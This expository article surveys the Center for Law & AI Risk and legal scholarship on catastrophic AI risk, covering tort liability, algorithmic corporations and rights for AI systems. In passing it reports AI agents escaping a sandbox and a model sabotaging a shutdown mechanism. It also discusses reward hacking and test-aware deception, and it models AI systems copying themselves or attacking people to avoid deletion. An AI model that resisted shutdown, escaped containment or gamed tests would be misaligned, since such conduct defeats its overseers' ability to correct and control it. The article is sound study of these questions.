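# The Center for Law & AI Risk and its legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk

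## The center, its workshops and its research agenda

The Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR) is a network of law professors, most of them American, who study how law could reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Peter Salib and Yonathan Arbel founded and jointly direct it. Salib is a tenured associate professor at the University of Houston, where he holds the W. Ronald Robins professorship. The university's page *Peter N. Salib* also lists him as an advisor to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and a contributing editor at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Arbel's background is in contracts, consumer protection and defamation. The University of Alabama School of Law's page *Yonathan Arbel* lists him as the William Alfred Rose Professor of Law. He may be moving to the University of Miami, whose *Technology Law* page carried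 a September 2026 item welcoming him to the law faculty, but Alabama's site still listed him on November 22.

Scholars in the network publish under their own names, and their proposals are not the center's positions. CLAIR is also separate from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, though they share people. Arbel is a senior research affiliate at LawAI, according to its page *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*, and Salib is a visiting senior fellow there. CLAIR shares only an acronym with the Center for Law, AI & Robotics (*CLAIR*) at the University of Southern Denmark.

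### Some basic concepts

In this literature, catastrophic risk means the chance of society-wide harm to human life, limb or freedom. Examples include an engineered pandemic and a government that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, even if nobody dies. The term does not cover a chatbot defaming one person, even if the victim has a strong legal claim.

Some of these harms require only a malicious user and an AI system that follows instructions. Others start with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers or users do not want. Misalignment need not be disastrous. If the operator notices it and switches the system off, the result is much like any other defective product. The greater worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop, correct or restrain the system. Small failures of containment have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's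 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their sandbox (a closed computing environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) discussed this breach and others at an August event with the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Law can address such risks through ex-ante rules and ex-post liability. Ex-ante rules, such as licenses to train large models, compulsory safety tests and outright bans, apply before anyone gets hurt. Ex-post liability applies afterwards, when a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. Much of this liability falls within private law, which governs relations between private parties and consists chiefly of contract, property and tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue for compensation. Liability also influences conduct in advance, because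 a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Neither regulation in advance nor liability afterward fits catastrophes well. A regulator who writes a rule in advance has to know which precautions work, and usually knows less about the system than the company that built it. A court has the advantage of hindsight, but damages can exceed everything a company owns, so the threat of liability deters it less than it should, and after the worst events there might be no functioning court to award damages.

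### From a workshop to a center

CLAIR grew out of an August 2023 workshop at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, attended by more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists. The lawyers came from constitutional law, cybersecurity, contracts and administrative law, among other fields, and the rest from areas such as engineering, public policy and philosophy. On March 11, 2024, eight law professors, including Salib, published the results of the workshop in Lawfare. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) set out some shared propositions and a research agenda, and announced the "newly formed" center. Seven of the eight professors now teach at American law schools, and the other, Noam Kolt, is at the Hebrew University.

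The participants agreed that AI would have large effects on the whole of society, but not on how large or how soon. They agreed that its benefits came with a potential for large-scale harm, including through bioterrorism, cyberattacks, manipulation and totalitarianism, and that these dangers would probably grow without adequate regulation. They also thought lawyers had a distinctive part to play in reducing them. Because the participants had accepted an invitation to an AI safety organization, their agreement is weak evidence of what law professors in general believe. The paper acknowledges that its list came from a small group at a single meeting.

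Arbel and colleagues base their argument for a separate field of AI safety law partly on features of the technology. AI systems perform many tasks that nobody explicitly programmed. Developers give them more and more autonomy and connect them to tools such as search engines, robotic arms or the controls of infrastructure. The systems can find ways to improve their own operation, and their complexity makes them very hard to audit. These features raise legal problems. Drug regulators, for instance, approve a medicine for a stated use, but a general-purpose system has no such use to approve. Autonomy complicates legal doctrines that depend on identifying the person who made a decision. Arbel and colleagues also cite outside pressures, including commercial competition, rivalry between states and the public's limited understanding of AI.

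On this account, lawyers would bring experience in writing rules for complex systems whose behavior is hard to predict, and knowledge of private incentives, collective action problems and both ex-ante and ex-post regulation. They would also act as translators between technologists, economists and others. That last point is plausible but not very distinctive, since economists and political scientists could say the same of themselves. The claim about alignment is stronger.

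### Alignment as a principal-agent problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In the article, Arbel and colleagues called it "another iteration of the principal-agent problem", which lawyers have long worked on.

A principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another, has its own interests and knows things the other does not. Shareholders, for example, want a profitable company, but the manager they hire may prefer an easier job or a larger company to run, and knows more about the business than they can learn from quarterly reports. No contract can specify what the manager should do in every situation, so the law imposes duties of loyalty and care, grants rights to inspect the books, and allows lawsuits against those who break the rules. Companies also use incentives, such as pay that depends on results.

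A developer's relationship to an AI system resembles that of shareholders to a manager. The developer cannot write down everything it wants either. It trains the system toward something measurable, and the system may learn to score well without doing what the developer had in mind, which engineers call reward hacking. A manager who inflates the accounts to earn a bonus does much the same thing. One of the agenda's private-law questions is what research on incomplete contracts and principal-agent relations can teach about reward hacking and badly specified goals.

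The analogy is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for finding remedies. Managers respond to law because they have savings and reputations to lose and want to avoid prison, and they share enough common sense with their employers to guess what a vague instruction means. An AI system today owns nothing that a court could seize. But developers, unlike employers, can directly, if imperfectly, shape their agent's motives through training.

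The analogy also leaves out harm to people outside the principal-agent relationship, which economists call an externality. The article warns of AI systems that "pursue goals that benefit their designers but harm society". Such a system does exactly what its principal wants, so making it more faithful to its developer would not help and might make things worse. The usual legal answers are regulation and tort.

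The remedies are a main subject of Salib's research. He describes law as an "alignment technology" because it gives powerful agents, such as corporations and states, reasons to behave well even when their goals conflict with everyone else's. The argument on the University of Houston page is that rule-of-law systems produce game-theoretic equilibria, stable patterns in which each party does best by keeping to its part given what the others do, and that these give misaligned corporations and states incentives against bad behavior. Salib wants to extend this arrangement to powerful AI systems by giving them legal rights and duties. With the philosopher Simon Goldstein, he has proposed rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a corporation acts through people whom the law can also reach and an AI system does not have to.

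### The open questions

The agenda consists of ten background questions and 54 more in eleven legal domains. The background questions are mostly about what to regulate, where and when. The first is what the regulated unit is. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, so a statute about "an AI system" might refer to the model, a single running copy or the product that customers buy. Much of the later work on individuation starts from this difficulty. Another is whether regulators should concentrate on research and development, on the hardware makers, software developers and AI labs in the middle of the chain, or on particular uses at the end. Advocates of system-level regulation think rules for each use will not be enough.

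The eighth question, which may be the hardest, is how to design audits for AI systems that could be inscrutable and, on some assumptions, deceitful. Most safety inspections depend on the thing inspected, such as a bridge, behaving the same way during the test as afterwards. If an AI system can recognize a test and adjust its behavior, a good result could mean either that the system is safe or that it is good at passing tests, and regulators who based licenses on such results would not know which.

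The domain questions are more concrete, and several show how a rule made for another purpose could get in the way of safety:

- In antitrust law, the authors ask whether AI companies would break the law by agreeing to pause or otherwise coordinate on safe development. The worry is a real one, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent.
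- In constitutional law, they ask whether an emergency government shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking". Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property, and a frontier model can be worth a great deal of money.
- The questions on military law include when a state answers for the decisions of an AI system that it developed or deployed, and when such a system's actions in another country's territory amount to an act of war.
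- In corporate law, they ask how limited liability affects the deployment of dangerous systems. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they enjoy all of the gains from a risky product and bear only part of a very large loss.
- On intellectual property, one question is whether patents and similar rights are the best way to reward safety research. A discovery that makes every company's models safer benefits many people who never pay for it, which leaves the discoverer with too little reason to look.

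The list leans toward the specialties of the people who wrote it. Constitutional and administrative law has nine questions, environmental law has two, and many of the questions assume American institutions. Some also don't fit well with the focus on catastrophe, such as how to distribute the benefits of AI innovation fairly or how to regulate the environmental harm from training. One reason is that the article defines "safety concerns" as large-scale harm to life, limb and freedom, but defines the field of "AI safety" more loosely, as the study of short- and long-term risks to life, bodily integrity, individual autonomy and the environment, with no threshold of scale. The questions are also unranked, so a young scholar who wanted to work on whatever would reduce catastrophic risk most would have to look elsewhere for advice on where to start.

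### Money and events

In the 2024 announcement, Arbel and colleagues promised that CLAIR would give scholars a community and a place to workshop papers, that is, discuss drafts with colleagues before publication. The group also planned to meet regularly, add members and update the list of questions from time to time. Little public information is available about how much of this has happened.

CLAIR's only documented funding is a $134,000 grant for general support, recommended in 2024 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors. The source was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's table of grants has only the word "Pledged" in the column for the receiving charity, which may mean that the center had no charity in place to accept the money. It is unclear when, or whether, the money arrived. The same round included $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety.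 CLAIR does not appear in the fund's 2025 or 2026 rounds.

An earlier attempt to raise money failed. Around the end of 2023, Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier, a fellow Lawfare author, sought funding for a symposium on AI safety at a top law review. They planned to issue a call for papers and hold a meeting of the selected authors, and the money would cover flights and hotels. They applied through Manifund, a platform where selected donors direct grants from a common pool, and argued that publication in a leading review would lend the subject prestige within legal academia and make later recruitment easier. Their main worry was that no leading review would want the symposium, in which case they might spend the money on something like a prize competition. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, backed the grant, but a rush of year-end grants had emptied the pool and Manifund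 could not pay. Nothing on record shows that the symposium later took place.

Later events are easier to connect with the two directors than with the center. Arbel and Salib gave a lunch talk on September 22, 2025, which Harvard Law School listed as *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025). The talk introduced catastrophic risk to people with no technical background, covered the debates over how soon and how likely transformative AI is, and left time for questions about legal careers in the field. The listing does not mention CLAIR. The evidence for a writers' retreat in Texas in February 2026 is even weaker, consisting of a repost on the social network Bluesky.

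In October 2026 the University of Miami's law school held a roundtable on algorithmic corporations, or A-Corps, which are companies that people own and AI systems run. The idea comes from work by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein. Scholars in corporate and commercial law, governance and bankruptcy attended (Beiley, 2026, *Miami Law convenes first-of-its-kind gathering*). Whether CLAIR helped organize the roundtable is undocumented.

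## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Suppose an AI agent that controls a chemical plant's valves opens the wrong one, and the gas injures a neighbor. The plant's owner chose the agent and another company developed it, but neither intended the harm. In an American court, the neighbor would most likely sue for negligence, under which defendants are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care.

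### How a claim would run today

The neighbor first picks defendants who are connected to the accident and can pay, probably the plant's owner and the developer. The AI system cannot be a defendant because the law does not treat it as a person. The neighbor must then prove that a defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of injury. To prove causation, the neighbor must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it.

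Breach of the duty of care is hard to prove. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge: a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. The plaintiff therefore has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. An expert can point to worn brakes after a truck accident, but a large model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so an expert may be unable to say which extra test or round of training would have prevented the harm. The developer can also argue that it did what its competitors do. Safety statutes and industry standards can help a court decide what care requires, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in Lawfare, but those for frontier AI are new. If no known precaution would have prevented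 the accident, a developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however severe the harm.

Foreseeability is the other weak point. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, suggests that the main challenge could come from developers who call a harm unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or complex way. The outcome then depends largely on how the court describes the harm. It is easy to foresee that an agent in charge of valves might release gas, but nobody could foresee that it would misread a maintenance note, conclude that a tank was empty and open valve 14. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, which favors the neighbor. But people use autonomous agents because the agents find their own way to a goal, so developers will be able to argue that a harm was unforeseeable more often than truck makers can.

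LawAI's 2024 report *Insuring emerging risks* covers three other forms of liability. Products liability does not require proof of carelessness, but the plaintiff must show a defect. Many courts expect the plaintiff to identify a safer design that the seller could have used, which again raises the problem of naming a precaution. Courts could also extend employers' liability for their workers to the users of AI agents. The third form is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which Gabriel Weil uses as the starting point for a proposal.

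### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil is a law professor at Touro University. His 2026 biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center mentions LawAI and the board of Principles of Intelligence but not CLAIR, so his proposal is best treated as related scholarship. In a 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identified two gaps in current law, which requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages (sums a court can add to compensation to punish or deter). He was highly confident about that description but called his remedies much more controversial.

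In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for any resulting injuries, even if they took reasonable precautions. Courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to extend it to training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. He grants that this would be a significant extension of the doctrine but thinks it fits the doctrine's rationale. The doctrine fits developers better than users, because few companies train frontier models but using one is now common.

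If judges agreed, the neighbor would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, but would still have to prove causation. The developer would also have to account for harm that reasonable care would not prevent when deciding whether to build the system at all, a decision courts rarely examine under negligence law.

Other tort scholars disagree. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind many products. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability across the board. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off because it could dramatically raise what they pay to insure against injury, and the added safety might not be worth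 the extra cost. This objection is strongest for common injuries that ordinary health or disability insurance would cover anyway, and weaker for a catastrophe that no ordinary policy would cover.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

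### Punitive damages for a near miss

Strict liability does little to deter catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or any court to hear. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. They would owe the victims' losses plus punitive damages for the much larger harm they risked.

An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how this would work. A developer deploys a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. (For scale, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.) The expected cost is

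$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million.

The same system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a warning incident, an accident with the same underlying cause but small enough that the victims can sue and collect. For the developer to face the full expected cost, each incident must carry

$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

in punitive damages. A developer that could remove both dangers for less than $100 million would then save money by doing so.

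This works only if precautions against the small accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that they do. In a crude version of his rule, if the precautions that would have prevented the accident remove a quarter of the catastrophic risk, the award falls to $2.5 billion.

A company could also cut its expected punitive damages to $50 million by halving the chance of a warning incident without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts that this is a potential problem and therefore wants the formula to put heavy weight on how closely the small harm tracks the large one. In principle, the formula also corrects for this, since a court would double the award to $20 billion, but only if it knew the incident had become half as likely.

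### Who could pay, and how much a court could award

A company with $5 billion in assets cannot pay a $10 billion award, so it is judgment-proof for the other half, and its expected punitive damages are at most $50 million. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. In a February 2026 talk, he proposed requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center. An insurer liable for a large award has a reason to inspect the system and charge more for a dangerous one. Compulsory insurance also affects developers who think the danger is imaginary. A developer that puts the chance of a warning incident at 1 in 10,000 expects to pay only $1 million, but the insurer bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk.

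Insurance does not replace liability, though. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they create. A company that would not be liable for harm has little to insure against. Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so Weil's plan would require changing the law there. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, limits financial penalties to $1 million, one ten-thousandth of the award in the example. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note this limit in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* and point out that the law does not focus on liability as an earlier, vetoed bill had.

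No private insurer could cover the $10 trillion either. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt competitor could not pay, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers and charge each a mandatory fee based on its risk. Both proposals spread the cost more widely, but the fee has the advantage that developers pay it before any catastrophe.

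The US Constitution may be a greater obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that punitive damages far above nine times the compensatory damages would rarely satisfy due process. If the warning incident did $50 million in damage, nine times that would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the award needed in the example. Judges may consider the harm a defendant could have done to the plaintiff. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

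In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests announcing strict liability and punitive damages before the first suitable case. That would give companies fair notice, which is one of the Court's concerns, but a statute cannot override the Constitution. A legislature could instead collect the $100 million as a tax, an alternative that comes up in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Officials would then have to estimate every system's risk without the evidence a court has after an incident.

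Even with that evidence, a jury would have to settle on two small probabilities, one of them for an event that has never happened. If the catastrophic risk is 1 in 10,000, the right award is $100 billion, and if it is 1 in a million, $1 billion. Each side could find a respectable expert to support its estimate. The AXRP interview also covers technical research that could help set the damages. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest effort with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that favors answers more common than the respondents predicted. His survey would set fees in an indemnity program, but a court could use a similar survey to set damages.

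In *The limits of liability*, an August 2024 post for LawAI, Weil acknowledged that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly if warning shots are unlikely. An example is a misaligned system that behaves well until it can escape control, which is among the cases that worry safety researchers most. He also gave the example of a lab that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry. The publication may contribute to later harm, but the connection is too remote for a lawsuit.

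Scholars disagree about how much to rely on tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give it a secondary role and choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people. Kevin Frazier, who once sought funding for a symposium with Arbel and Salib, has argued for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation and considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warns that a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum. Weil's argument is stronger on catastrophic risk, because waiting for norms to settle is dangerous if society might not recover from the first serious accident.

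### Which AI did it?

All of these proposals assume that a court can tell whose AI system caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts often won't be able to. In their example, set in 2030, a homeowner lets a Claude assistant speed up the internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and the Qwens also consult MeshBoost, a fictional network-mapping service with its own AI agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's network, which an unidentified agent entered using default passwords. The logs contain the name of a Claude build that nobody claims, and the Qwens no longer exist.

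It is unclear how many agents the story contains. The Claudes started out identical, but each then had its own task and memory. Models from different companies may work together so closely that they act as a single agent. A long-running agent can receive new weights, prompts and memories until nothing of the original remains, while other agents last only seconds. Researchers cannot reliably determine a system's goals from its internal numbers, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

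Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two problems of identity. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a person or company that might have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think the law needs both because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. When a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee alongside Walmart or instead of it, because the employee was best placed to prevent the crime.

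Penalties of this kind work only if they fall on the right agent. The paper uses the example of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna takes the blame for everything. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop her. If the twins do not care which of them succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to keep pursuing what they both want, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

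There is some evidence that AI systems differ in this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt described the machine as hosting their only copy. This could mean that some models care about the survival of their copies, although small changes in a prompt can alter behavior for many reasons. The three scholars also built an online simulation to persuade skeptics that AI agents respond to legal incentives at all. It is a useful demonstration, but responding to simulated payoffs is easier than weighing a distant and uncertain lawsuit.

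### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is the A-corp, the AI-run company that the Miami roundtable discussed. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a public registry would record the owners and the company's digital keys.

In the network case, Claude would hold the master key to a company that the paper calls Personal Assistant A-corp #47291. Each copy would get a token, which is a limited digital permission. One copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, and another could spend up to $100. The Qwens could look at nearby routers and take notes. Banks and other businesses would check a token before accepting an instruction, and every action would leave a signature. FBI investigators could trace the signature through the chain of delegation to the master key, the A-corp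 and its human owner, without having to decide how many Claudes there had been.

However, the audit trail is much better at recording authorized purchases than trespass. In the example, the contractor's router accepted a default password and did not require a token, so the break-in itself might have left no signature. Arbel and his co-authors accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because accidents happen between strangers and some agents will lie. They would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Even then, some old routers would have no way to check credentials.

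If the network's victims sued and won, the A-corp would pay from its own assets. The owner would normally have limited liability, but courts could reach the owner's personal wealth if the A-corp had too little capital or was a cover for fraud. Anyone who directed the break-in or negligently created the system would remain liable. Limited liability is in tension with Weil's concern about judgment-proof companies, since it allows a dangerous agent to operate with few assets at stake. The three scholars favor it partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and say that the law could move to unlimited liability if that proved necessary.

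Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the same arrangement. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and a careless or misaligned subordinate could make the A-corp lose both, so the agent with the master key would share broad powers only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines. This is plausible for ordinary commerce, where an A-corp has many transactions to learn from and something to lose each time. The arrangement offers much less protection against an agent that behaves well until it is strong enough to ignore the courts. They reply that the system would keep such an agent's assets where courts could see and seize them, and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop it.

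On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a simpler version of the idea, a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcomed the liability rule but objected that the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. Victims entitled to compensation would therefore have no reliable way to identify the company responsible.

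## Contract, property and tort rights for AI systems

An A-corp would have human owners whom a court could find. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and argue that some AI systems should work for themselves and hold their own contract, property and tort rights, which they call private law rights. They defend these rights as a way to keep people safe, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

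### Why punishment would not deter

The law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. The company may copy, retrain or delete the system at will, and it has good reason to do so if the system is misaligned. A system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. If the system resisted, the courts, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. An AI system that can plan ahead would expect this. It cannot achieve its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to copy itself to other computers or to disable the people who might try to shut it down. Shutting the system down therefore benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

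New penalties would not deter an AI system that owns nothing a court could take and already expects to be deleted whether or not it hurts someone.

The argument covers AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that can anticipate what people will do. It is also limited to moderate-power systems, meaning those that people cannot reliably control but that would still face real risks in a conflict. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one might have nothing to fear from them.

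### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a two-player game between humanity and the AI systems, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. They use "attack" broadly to include people shutting a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
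|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If the AI expects an attack, fighting back gives it 1,000 instead of 0. If it expects peace, a surprise attack gives it 5,000 instead of 3,000. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both would prefer the 3,000 each gets from mutual peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

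The payoffs are assumed, and they imply that striking first helps and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape. The table is useful for comparing legal remedies, but it is not evidence that war is likely.

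### A right not to be deleted

One remedy would be to give AI systems basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Scholars who worry that AI systems might suffer often favor such protections. The owner could still make the system work almost entirely for the owner's benefit, but could not destroy it.

In the model, people can now exploit the AI, which can obey or attack. If it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The result is peace, but it depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they stopped, the AI would gain by attacking, since it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

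This peace is also fragile. The rights in effect transfer part of people's 5,000 to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need to keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lone attack is worth only 3,999. Once people hand over 1,000, they have 2,999 left, and exploitation is no longer worthwhile. No version of the rights can then produce the peaceful result, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

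A promise to respect such rights is also hard to believe. Everything the AI gains from them comes at people's expense, so it has reason to expect people to take the rights back. And if people think AI systems will grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can.

### How trade changes the game

Contracts solve a smaller version of the same problem. A buyer who has received the goods does best by not paying, and a seller who has received the money does best by not delivering. Without a court, two strangers might not trade. A court that makes the defaulter pay removes the temptation, and both sides gain from the exchange.

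People and AI systems could not use a contract to rule out war, because after a war there might be no court to enforce it and nobody left to sue. They could make ordinary bargains, though, because courts would still exist to enforce them if either side broke the agreement. For example, people might trade an AI system computing time, to use as it liked, for a vaccine. The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and tort rights, so that people could not smash its hardware with impunity.

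In the model, each successful trade gives each side a payoff of 3. The most successful attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading round after round. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Unlike negative rights, trade makes both sides richer, so people have a selfish reason to keep their promises.

However, trade does not remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack. If one side attacks, the other still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights could provide some of that assurance by showing what people intend to do. They also argue that cooperation is risk dominant, which roughly means it is the better choice for a player who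 thinks the other side is equally likely to cooperate or attack.

Their numbers do not quite support this. If the other side is equally likely to attack or not, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, so trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to beat it, not just more than 5,000. If trade is worth only 5,001, even a 0.1% or so chance that the other side will attack makes attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 50,000, trading is better unless the chance of an attack is above about 98%. (These calculations are not in the article.) The argument therefore depends on trade being worth far more than conquest.

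### Patience and the last round

The model also ignores discounting, the practice of valuing a future gain less than the same gain today. A footnote in the article suggests that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins. That is true only if the players are very patient. Suppose each side values a gain one round from now at a fraction *d* of the same gain today. By a calculation that the article does not make, endless trade is then worth

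3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, and adding rounds cannot help because the sum already includes all of them. A 0.1% chance in each round that trade will break down for good has the same effect.

The best reply is that rounds could be short. If both sides discount the future at 5% a year, 82 rounds a year are enough, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts. But shorter rounds help only if each round is still worth 3. At a 5% discount rate, trade has to bring each side about 5% of what it could seize in a successful attack, every year. That is a lot if an attacker could seize most of the world's resources, though an economy growing very fast because of AI might produce that much.

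The appendix has a different problem. In its three-round game, each round of trade adds 4 to each side's total, so two sides that always cooperate finish with 12. A lone attacker finishes with 10, no matter when it attacks. An attacker in the third round therefore loses the 8 it earned in the first two, and it is not obvious why, since a vaccine, for example, still works after a war. If attackers kept their earlier gains, a side that attacked in the last round would finish with 18 instead of 12. Each side would foresee this and have a reason to attack in the second round instead and, by the same reasoning, in the first.

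The main model avoids this because it has no known last round, and another footnote acknowledges that cooperation depends on that. With an open horizon, it does not matter whether an attacker keeps its earlier gains, because at any moment each side compares only the value of future trade with the value of attacking. The 1,667 rounds therefore have to lie in the future, and a long history of peaceful trade would not protect people once both sides could foresee when trade would end.

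Salib accepted much of this in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025). Filan asked whether each side might attack early because it expected a war later. Salib replied that being "medium worried" was about right, and agreed that a predictable date for war would bring the war forward to today. He also called the model's two players and lack of a discount rate unrealistic, and invited specialists in computational game theory to improve it.

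There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review of research on trade and conflict, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike the groups studied, might be able to copy themselves and do without human labor.

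### What people would have to sell

For trade to last, people must have something that AI systems want. At first, people could sell resources they already own, such as computers, but they could sell each one only once. After that, they would have to sell their labor.

For a while, people might remain better than AI systems at some jobs, such as delicate manual work. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to run out eventually, so they base their argument on comparative advantage instead. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is better at the job, but she should still hire Betty, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

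A misaligned AI system that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it is better than people at everything. It has a limited number of chips, so any chip time it spends steering a maintenance robot is time it cannot spend finding primes. In return for the work, it could give people a vaccine formula, which it can produce easily. Because there are infinitely many primes, it always has a better use for its chips than maintenance. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it gains by leaving the maintenance to people.

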